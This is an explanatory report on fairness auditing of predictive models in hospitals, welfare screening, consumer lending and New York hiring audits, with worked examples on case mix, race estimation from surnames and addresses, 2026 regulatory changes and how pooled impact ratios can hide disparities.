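Once an auditor has explained a gap, the hospital still has to decide whether the gap matters. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN* that this depends on how staff use the score. For a sepsis alert, they prioritize missed cases, citing evidence that each hour's delay in treating septic shock lowers survival by about 7.6%. They would compare groups at a fixed alarm rate, since staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. They also prioritize missed cases for readmission models, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly wastes a nurse's time.

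For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a false alarm can do more harm than a missed death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may talk to the family too early about limiting treatment. A hospital that used the same fairness metric for its sepsis alert and its mortality model would probably be checking the wrong type of error for one of them.

When places are limited, who gets one depends on how the hospital ranks patients. Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example has 350 monitored beds and gives them to the 350 patients with a 60% risk. Group A's missing data would no longer matter, because they affect only patients further down the list. It would then be useful to compare how sick the last patients to get a bed are in each group. Researchers made this comparison for the care programme that used cost as a proxy for illness.

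*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) evaluates a model on 62,285 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. It reports the metric that Roy and colleagues recommend for readmission.

| Group | Cases | AUC | Readmissions missed | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.689 | 38.6% | 28.5% |
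| Black | 11,299 | 0.694 | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.684 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.683 | 37.2% | 29.3% |
| Other or unknown | 4,119 | 0.690 | 40.5% | 28.9% |

The developers allowed gaps of up to 10 percentage points in missed readmissions and 0.05 in AUC. The model stayed well within both limits, so they made no correction. But it missed nearly four in ten readmissions in every group, and more than seven in ten of its flags were wrong, so a hospital could accept the fairness result and still reject the model. The table leaves out false positive rates. The share of readmissions missed and the share of flags that were wrong are almost equal across groups, so by Chouldechova's identity, false positive rates must differ noticeably if readmission rates do.

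Each row also combines men and women, and patients with different kinds of insurance. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and Paul (2026) used the same database to study predictions of death in intensive care. They warn that conclusions about fairness can depend strongly on the metric and on how finely the evaluator divides the groups.

### Other hospitals and later years

A result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a chest X-ray system tested on five datasets at a fixed threshold. Its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 43%.

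Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether a model's fairness also carries over to new data. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models made the errors most likely to hurt patients in each group, such as declaring a sick person's X-ray normal. On the Boston data, these error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

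Case mix does not seem to fully explain the gaps. Models tended to have larger gaps when the researchers could recover more information about age, race or sex from their internal features. For age gaps in identifying normal X-rays, the correlation was 0.82. Since the models all learned from the same hospital's images, differences between patients can't explain why some models had larger gaps than others. Yang and colleagues conclude that models were using demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

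Methods for removing these shortcuts narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably transfer to other sites. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait studied, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. Overall accuracy transferred much better. A hospital, or a body that accredits health AI, therefore needs fairness results from the site where staff will use the model.

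Results also change over time at the same organisation. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset covered 1.74 million operations.

At the start, the readmission model's true positive rate was 14 points lower for women than for men, and its false positive rate was 11 points lower. Women also had fewer readmissions, the same pattern as Group B in the sepsis example. There was no clear difference between the sexes in AUC or calibration. Case mix may therefore explain much of the gap, although women accounted for only 7.6% of operations in 2013 and their figures are imprecise.

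The gaps later drifted. The researchers also tested updated versions of the models, which they recalibrated whenever accuracy across all patients slipped (six times for readmission). When fairness was already drifting, these updates sometimes restored it and sometimes widened the gaps. The population was 91% male, so errors affecting women had little influence on the updating procedure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

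Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It is the clearest documented case of a system that passed fairness tests after an adjustment, then showed different disparities in live use. The city gave the code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran tests for its journalists on data that the city could not legally share.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality or gender. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in several ways.

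| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, and this difference could account for part of the gap. But the base rates came from officials' judgments, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

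To close the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom officials had considered worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among the rest. When the city tested the new version on past applications, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last measure grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

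In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the adjusted model. The adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. Lighthouse also found that the pilot led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's own project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting better performance and fewer false positives than the old method, and it calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate.

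The reason for the reversal is unclear. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks this mismatch made the threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the disparity changed direction. That might be due, for example, to selection, since the training data covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, or to chance, since the pilot was small.

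After the pilot, Amsterdam returned to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that their mistakes also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that it treated groups more equally than caseworkers did.

### When adjustment explains away discrimination

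Critics of adjustment reply that it can also excuse real discrimination. Suppose group A's patients arrive sicker because doctors refer them later. Adjusting for severity would correctly show that the alert treats equally sick patients alike, but it would take the late referrals as given, even though they may be discriminatory.

Corbett-Davies and Goel, who doubt that error rates are a good test of fairness, describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. It scores people only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history, and refuses loans in postcodes with high default rates, where most of its Black applicants live. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, an auditor who adjusts for postcode will find no gap between the two groups, even though the bank is refusing Black applicants who could repay.

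Pfohl and colleagues warn that their own method can't always distinguish case mix from a poor model. Suppose the sepsis model couldn't separate patients with a 5% risk from those with a 20% risk in either group. It would catch 67% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, and after reweighting, the whole gap would appear to come from case mix. But the model would miss 135 cases in total, compared with 65 if it had the full data.

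Software that diagnoses the cause of a gap can fail in a similar way. Roy and colleagues tested such a diagnostic on artificial patient data, where they knew the cause. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-ins for group membership, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

An auditor should therefore defend every variable used in an adjustment. Age may be a reasonable adjustment for a sepsis alert, but severity on arrival is harder to defend without evidence that both groups reached hospital equally quickly. Training a separate model for each group also helps show whether the shared model is worse than it needs to be. When Pfohl and colleagues trained separate models for the income task, miscalibration fell for a small category that combined Native American and Pacific Islander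 people, which adding race and ethnicity to the shared model had not achieved.

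## Auditing lenders without knowing borrowers' race

Hospitals usually record their patients' race, so an auditor can sort patients into groups, but auditors of most US lenders can't do the same with borrowers. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, so that staff cannot use the answers against them. The main exception is mortgages, where federal law requires lenders to collect the information. A company that offers credit cards, car loans or personal loans may collect it for a self-test, but otherwise has no record of it. The missing data hinders both regulators and lenders' own compliance officers, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019).

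Some lenders must also collect data on small-business loans. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) cut back that requirement, removing data on prices and reasons for denial, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. For most other consumer credit, auditors have to estimate race.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust those figures for the applicant's neighbourhood.

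In the 2010 census, about 71% of people named Smith were white, 23% were Black and 6% belonged to other groups. Suppose an applicant named Smith lives in a neighbourhood that is 30% white, 60% Black and 10% other. The national shares in 2010 were about 64%, 12% and 24%. The surname figures already reflect each group's share of the national population, so the auditor only needs to know how much more or less common each group is in this neighbourhood than nationally.

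| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of people named Smith | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 2. Neighbourhood share divided by national share | 30/64 = 0.47 | 60/12 = 5.00 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| 3. Row 1 multiplied by row 2 | 0.333 | 1.150 | 0.025 |
| 4. Row 3 divided by its total, 1.508 | 22% | 76% | 2% |

The applicant has an estimated 76% chance of being Black. For a Smith in a neighbourhood that is 90% white and 3% Black, the same steps give 5%. (BISG normally uses six racial and ethnic categories; the table combines four of them.)

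The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This is only roughly true. For example, Americans with Vietnamese surnames tend to live in different places from those with Japanese surnames, but both groups count as Asian.

The auditor can set a cut-off, such as 50%, and treat everyone whose probability of being Black is above it as Black. Alternatively, the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so that this applicant counts as 0.76 of a Black applicant and 0.22 of a white one.

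### How the estimate distorts a disparity

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on mortgage applications that recorded applicants' true race, using location to predict race. Cut-offs generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off chosen, while weighting tended to understate it.

An invented example shows how both errors arise. Two lenders each receive 200 applications from a mostly Black neighbourhood and 200 from a mostly white one. All applicants are Black or white. Black applicants make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the estimated probabilities match these shares exactly. Each lender approves 100 people in the first neighbourhood and 150 in the second.

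| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black area: Black applicants approved | 80 of 160 | 72 of 160 |
| Mostly Black area: white applicants approved | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Mostly white area: Black applicants approved | 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Mostly white area: white applicants approved | 120 of 160 | 126 of 160 |
| True impact ratio for Black applicants | 55% / 70% = 0.79 | 48% / 77% = 0.62 |
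| Ratio using a 50% cut-off | 50% / 75% = 0.67 | 50% / 75% = 0.67 |
| Ratio using weights | 55% / 70% = 0.79 | 55% / 70% = 0.79 |

Lender 1 treats Black and white neighbours alike. Weighting measures the lender's racial disparity correctly, but the cut-off exaggerates it by comparing the two neighbourhoods instead of the two races. That comparison leaves out Black applicants in the area with more approvals and white applicants in the area with fewer.

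Lender 2 approves Black applicants less often than white applicants from the same neighbourhood. Both methods understate this disparity, and weighting entirely misses the gap between neighbours. Chen and colleagues attribute the error in the weighted estimate to any remaining link between race and approval among people with the same estimated probability. Weighting is therefore least reliable when a lender treats otherwise similar applicants differently by race, which is what many auditors most want to detect.

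An auditor without race data would see identical files from the two lenders. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* proves more generally that proxies such as surname and address, on their own, can usually only limit a disparity to a range. In the example, Black applicants could have received anywhere from 60 to 140 of the 250 approvals. Their approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.27 times the rate for white applicants, so the auditor can't tell which group the lender favours.

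To narrow the range, the auditor has to make a further assumption. BIRDiE, the method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Suppose that in the mostly Black area, 100 applicants have surnames that imply a 90% chance of being Black, and another 100 have surnames that imply a 70% chance. Lender 2 would approve about 47.5% of the first group and 52.5% of the second. A 20-point difference in the probability of being Black therefore corresponds to a 5-point difference in approvals, which implies a 25-point gap between Black and white applicants. This matches the true approval rates of 45% and 70%. Lender 1 would approve 50% of both groups, so the estimated gap between Black and white applicants in that area would be zero.

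The assumption can fail if a loan officer reacts to the name itself, or if surnames within a racial group are linked to income, perhaps because some belong mainly to recent immigrants. The method also needs a lot of data, because a 5-point difference between two sets of 100 people could easily be due to chance. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) instead tries to improve the racial estimates by adding other facts about the applicant. An auditor can check any of these methods on a lender's mortgage customers, whose race is on record, but the errors may differ for people who apply for credit cards or car loans.

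### What a lending audit tests

For approvals, auditors usually compute the adverse impact ratio, the lenders' version of the impact ratio, with estimated race in place of recorded race. Interest rates, credit limits and scores have no simple yes or no, so auditors use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (group's average − comparison group's average) / standard deviation

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the figures vary across borrowers. If Black borrowers pay 16.5% on average, white borrowers pay 15%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the SMD is 0.3. A common convention from psychology treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the lender's rates varied twice as much, the SMD would fall to 0.15, but Black borrowers would still pay about $150 a year more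 on a $10,000 loan, so readers also need the gap in percentage points or dollars. Only approved applicants receive an interest rate, so a lender could show similar average rates for both groups because it rejected the applicants it would have charged most.

Neither metric adjusts for credit risk. If the audit finds a large gap, analysts usually look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. They remove or replace inputs, change the training settings, or add a penalty for disparity during training. They may produce hundreds of candidate models, then compare them on accuracy and adverse impact ratio. The accuracy estimates are uncertain because lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

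In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. AUC measures how well each model ranks applicants by risk. The ratio compares a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
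| Logistic regression, a simple and interpretable model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model cannot easily predict an applicant's group from the first model's output. Alcarva also tried reweighing the training data, which raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. He concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

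Whether the debiased model counts as an alternative of similar accuracy depends on what the lender uses now. It is better than the logistic regression on both measures, so a lender using logistic regression would have little reason to refuse it. A lender using the neural network would lose 2.7 points of AUC by switching. The higher ratios alone can't rule out levelling down.

### Upstart, Apple Card and Earnest

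Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

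The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin it considered statistically and practically significant. It did not find a comparable gap in interest rates, or evidence that the model's inputs were proxies for race. It then searched for a less discriminatory model and found one that it thought Upstart could use, but Upstart did not adopt it. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the two sides still could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative performs well enough.

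One possible rule is to accept any alternative whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the current model's. With 20,000 applications and the default rate in Alcarva's data, an AUC of about 0.73 has a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way. If the lender tested its models on only a fifth of those applications, the margin would be about 2.4 points. A lender with less data would therefore have to accept a bigger loss of accuracy, which is hard to justify. Comparing both models on the same applicants would detect smaller differences, but even a real difference may cost the lender very little. Expected profit is probably a better guide than AUC, although someone still has to decide how much profit a lender should give up. Upstart had agreed to the monitorship voluntarily, so there was no judge or regulator to make that decision.

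In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers described similar experiences. The complaints led the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, to investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

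The department interviewed witnesses, reviewed the bank's records and policies, and analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, and said that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. It explained that spouses who share finances can still have different credit histories, and that the bank was allowed to assess each spouse separately. It also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

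Many news outlets reported that the regulator had cleared Goldman of bias, which is a fair summary of the legal finding but omits that the regulator tested whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. If women have shorter credit histories because earlier lenders put accounts in their husbands' names, comparing men and women with the same history won't show that disadvantage. The finding also covered only one bank's past decisions on one card in one state.

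The third case concerned a single model input, the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former borrowers who default on their federal student loans. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used this rate, reducing approvals and worsening loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. The rate describes an applicant's fellow students, so a graduate with a good income and no missed payments could lose points because of where they studied.

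The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. An audit of the model's scores alone could miss such a rule, because the rule rejects applicants regardless of their score. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and set up formal oversight. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is evidence of what a state may challenge but does not prove that the model was unlawful.

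### What Regulation B requires now

The allegations against Earnest drew on both federal credit law and Massachusetts consumer law. At the time, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", in wording dating from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Regulation B's official commentary covered whether less disparate means would meet the lender's business need equally well, which gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models.

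The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025 and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for the effects test. It still prohibits intentional discrimination, including neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to favour or disfavour a protected group. A low adverse impact ratio is therefore no longer enough to suggest a violation under the regulation, although it might still support a claim that the lender discriminated intentionally. The CFPB left it to the courts to decide how much statistical evidence such a claim needs.

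The CFPB based the change on the wording of the credit act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, relying heavily on its ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act has no such phrase. Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments, replied that the Court had also allowed these claims under another section of the housing law that lacks the phrase. The CFPB answered that a nearby exemption for appraisers makes sense only if that section covers disparate impact, and that the credit act contains nothing similar. Two federal appeals courts have found that the credit act allows the claims, though the CFPB dismisses their reasoning as limited. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows them.

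The CFPB also fears that the effects test pushes lenders to balance results by race and may deter them from adopting new policies that would expand credit. The agency's opponents point out that it offered no examples of lenders doing this. They add that credit is unlike college admissions, because approving one applicant need not mean rejecting another.

Several lenders' groups had asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. The new rule does not ban BISG, but a lender that uses the results to choose between models may worry about being accused of considering race.

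The CFPB had already stopped enforcing the old standard. Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes the agency as saying it had closed the relevant parts of its examinations and investigations and ended existing orders that relied on disparate impact.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations sued the CFPB over the new rule in federal court in Massachusetts, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports two lawsuits against the rule.

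Most lenders still have reasons to test. Mortgage lenders remain open to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will have its largest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. It also notes that state laws have not changed. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states intend to enforce protections for access to loans, among others. New Jersey's rule on less discriminatory alternatives covers lending as well as hiring, so a national lender that stopped looking for such alternatives after July 2026 would be taking a risk there.

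In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is strongest when a lender sets different thresholds by race, and weaker when a lender removes an input such as the cohort default rate for everyone after finding that it adds little accuracy.

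### What to disclose when group data are incomplete

A lender that keeps testing has to explain results based on incomplete demographic data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine disclosures.

| What the audit should disclose | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|
| Every model or fairness fix the auditor considered | Taking a change in the list of candidates for a real effect |
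| The rule for choosing among them, including the accuracy loss allowed | Accepting a recommendation without knowing its basis |
| Which candidates make identical predictions | Taking a new name for a new model |
| How often the result changes in a rerun with complete data | Blaming missing data for random variation |
| How many people have a known group, and how many do not | Taking the coverage of the data on trust |
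| Whether some groups are missing more often than others | Assuming that data are missing evenly |
| Gaps for combined groups, such as Black women | Missing harm that separate results for race and sex conceal |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, next to overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes in a rerun | Treating an unstable ranking as settled |

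The list comes from an experiment with US census survey data. Tomar repeatedly chose between an ordinary model and four fairness fixes, hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the software. Hiding labels changed the chosen method 37.3% of the time, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it 53.8% of the time. (The seed sets the program's random choices, including which records it samples.) The audit was therefore already unstable with complete labels, and a reader who saw only the first figure would wrongly attribute that instability to missing labels.

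With no labels at all, the choice changed 60.2% of the time. But two of the fixes have no effect without group labels, so their predictions were identical to the ordinary model's, and the software broke these ties alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

Tomar also examined a fix that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. When it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for some combination of race and sex 94.2% of the time. Ordinary reruns did the same 55% of the time. However, the 94.2% figure comes mostly from models that the auditor would have rejected anyway. Under the audit's main selection rule, a model can be recommended only if its accuracy is within one percentage point of the ordinary model's, and only 1.7% of the cases in which the fix narrowed a gap met that limit. Among those, the fix made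 things worse for some combination 61.7% of the time, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55% baseline.

Most of these disclosures require only a rerun or figures the auditor already has, but they do not fully solve the lender's problem. Tomar hid the labels from the software but used the true labels to measure the results, whereas a credit card company has to use estimated race for that too. Its audit should also disclose how it estimated race, whether it used a cut-off or weights, how many applicants it could not match to a surname or address, and how the method performed on people whose race is known. Either lender in the example of 400 applications would then publish both 0.67 and 0.79, along with the range from 0.32 to 1.27 that the data allow without further assumptions.

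## What New York's hiring audits report and what pooling hides

Most lenders have to estimate an applicant's race, but employers can invite job applicants to report it. Many applicants leave the question blank, so hiring audits also rely on incomplete data. New York City has made employers publish their audits since July 2023, which lets outsiders see how large the gaps are. But a single published impact ratio may combine applicants for many jobs at many companies, and this pooling can hide a disparity that exists in every one of those jobs.

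### What the law requires

Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to notify candidates and publish a yearly bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "disparate impact audit" because these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. An employer can comply without checking whether its tool rejects older or disabled applicants more often.

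The audit law sets no passing score and requires no action after a bad result, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool, and still comply. Using the tool might still violate the city's ban on discrimination, which a separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces. Readers often apply the four-fifths cut-off themselves, but it is not a legal test for discrimination.

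Audits of scoring tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

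The auditor also has some choice over which data to use and which results to report. Historical data come from the tool's use on real candidates, and the auditor may combine them across employers and types of job. If there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that are not historical. The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

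### What 116 audits reported

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list. Some organisations had posted a new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous one.

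These audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers a tool, so an outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Companies with poor results may also be less willing to publish them, in which case the 116 audits would show better results than audits of hiring software in general.

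Even so, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each audit's comparisons by sex, by race and by both separately, and found that 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

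Wright and colleagues had found a more reassuring result in 13 earlier reports, where 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have a 71% chance of including at least one below 0.8. The same audit could therefore support both a vendor's claim that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 and a critic's claim that at least one is below it.

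Some of the reported ratios were also misleading. The rules compare every group with the one selected at the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. The auditors had used a comparison group with a lower selection rate, which inflates the other groups' ratios. For two tools from the vendor HackerRank, one of which detects plagiarism, being "selected" was not the result an applicant would want, and Gerchick and colleagues left both out of their analysis of impact ratios.

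Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the source in the rest. In one audit, the test data consisted of scores from a random number function. Random scores can't be used to measure how a tool treats people. If the function ignores group membership, a large enough sample will give ratios close to 1 for any tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

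In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. Reports from several employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, contained identical results for the same HireVue assessments, possibly because the auditor pooled data across employers. Someone applying to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in its audit had applied there.

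### Applicants who did not state their race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires employers to disclose how many people the calculation leaves out. Gerchick and colleagues used that number to work out how far the true impact ratio could be from the published one.

Let *a*<sub>app</sub> be the number of known applicants from a group, *a*<sub>sel</sub> the number of them the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate, SR, would lie within these bounds:

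*a*<sub>sel</sub> / (*a*<sub>app</sub> + *x*) ≤ SR ≤ (*a*<sub>sel</sub> + *x*) / (*a*<sub>app</sub> + *x*)

The lower bound assumes the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound assumes it selected them all. Dividing both by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants known to be in group A (50%) and 45 of 100 known to be in group B (45%). The published ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their group.

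| Assumption about the 50 | Group B's lowest rate | Group B's highest rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All belong to group B | 45/150 = 30% | 95/150 = 63% | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| Same mix as known applicants, so 10 belong to group B | 45/110 = 41% | 55/110 = 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |

Under the first assumption, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test had a lower bound below 0.8. Under the second, 28% did. They considered the first assumption unlikely to hold in practice. Their reading of earlier research suggested that the second was also unlikely, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

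Under the second assumption, the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones, but the tool could still have rejected all of them. If it had selected them at the same rates as known applicants from their groups, the ratio in the example would stay at 0.90. The 70% and 28% are therefore the shares of published ratios for which the true figure could be below 0.8, not estimates of how many tools fall below it.

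Auditors could narrow the bounds by using the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, which the vendor already has. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, the ratio in the example must be between 0.68 and 1.19, whatever groups those applicants belong to. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the number selected, which the law does not require. It would help least with very small groups. Many audits had few or no Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, so a handful of unknown applicants could move that group's ratio to almost any value.

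### From ratios to "passed"

The law sets no passing score, so a "pass" in one of these audits is the auditor's or vendor's own judgment. The auditor BABL AI stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when it audited the vendor Eightfold's matching model without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI reported that a tool had failed in any respect. The firm may still have failed some tools, because a client with a failing tool might fix it, stop using it or not publish the audit.

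Another audit's dashboard labeled results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", but the audit used only test data. A third vendor, Sense, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group, so readers could not check even the impact ratios.

News coverage made similar claims before most of the audits existed. The law requires companies to measure and publish a disparity, whatever its size, but in the summer of 2023 NBC News reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and Gizmodo described the law similarly. By 2024, headlines called the law a failure that everyone ignored.

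### How pooling cancels a disparity

Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the same vendor's software screens them all.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60, for group B |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71, for group A |
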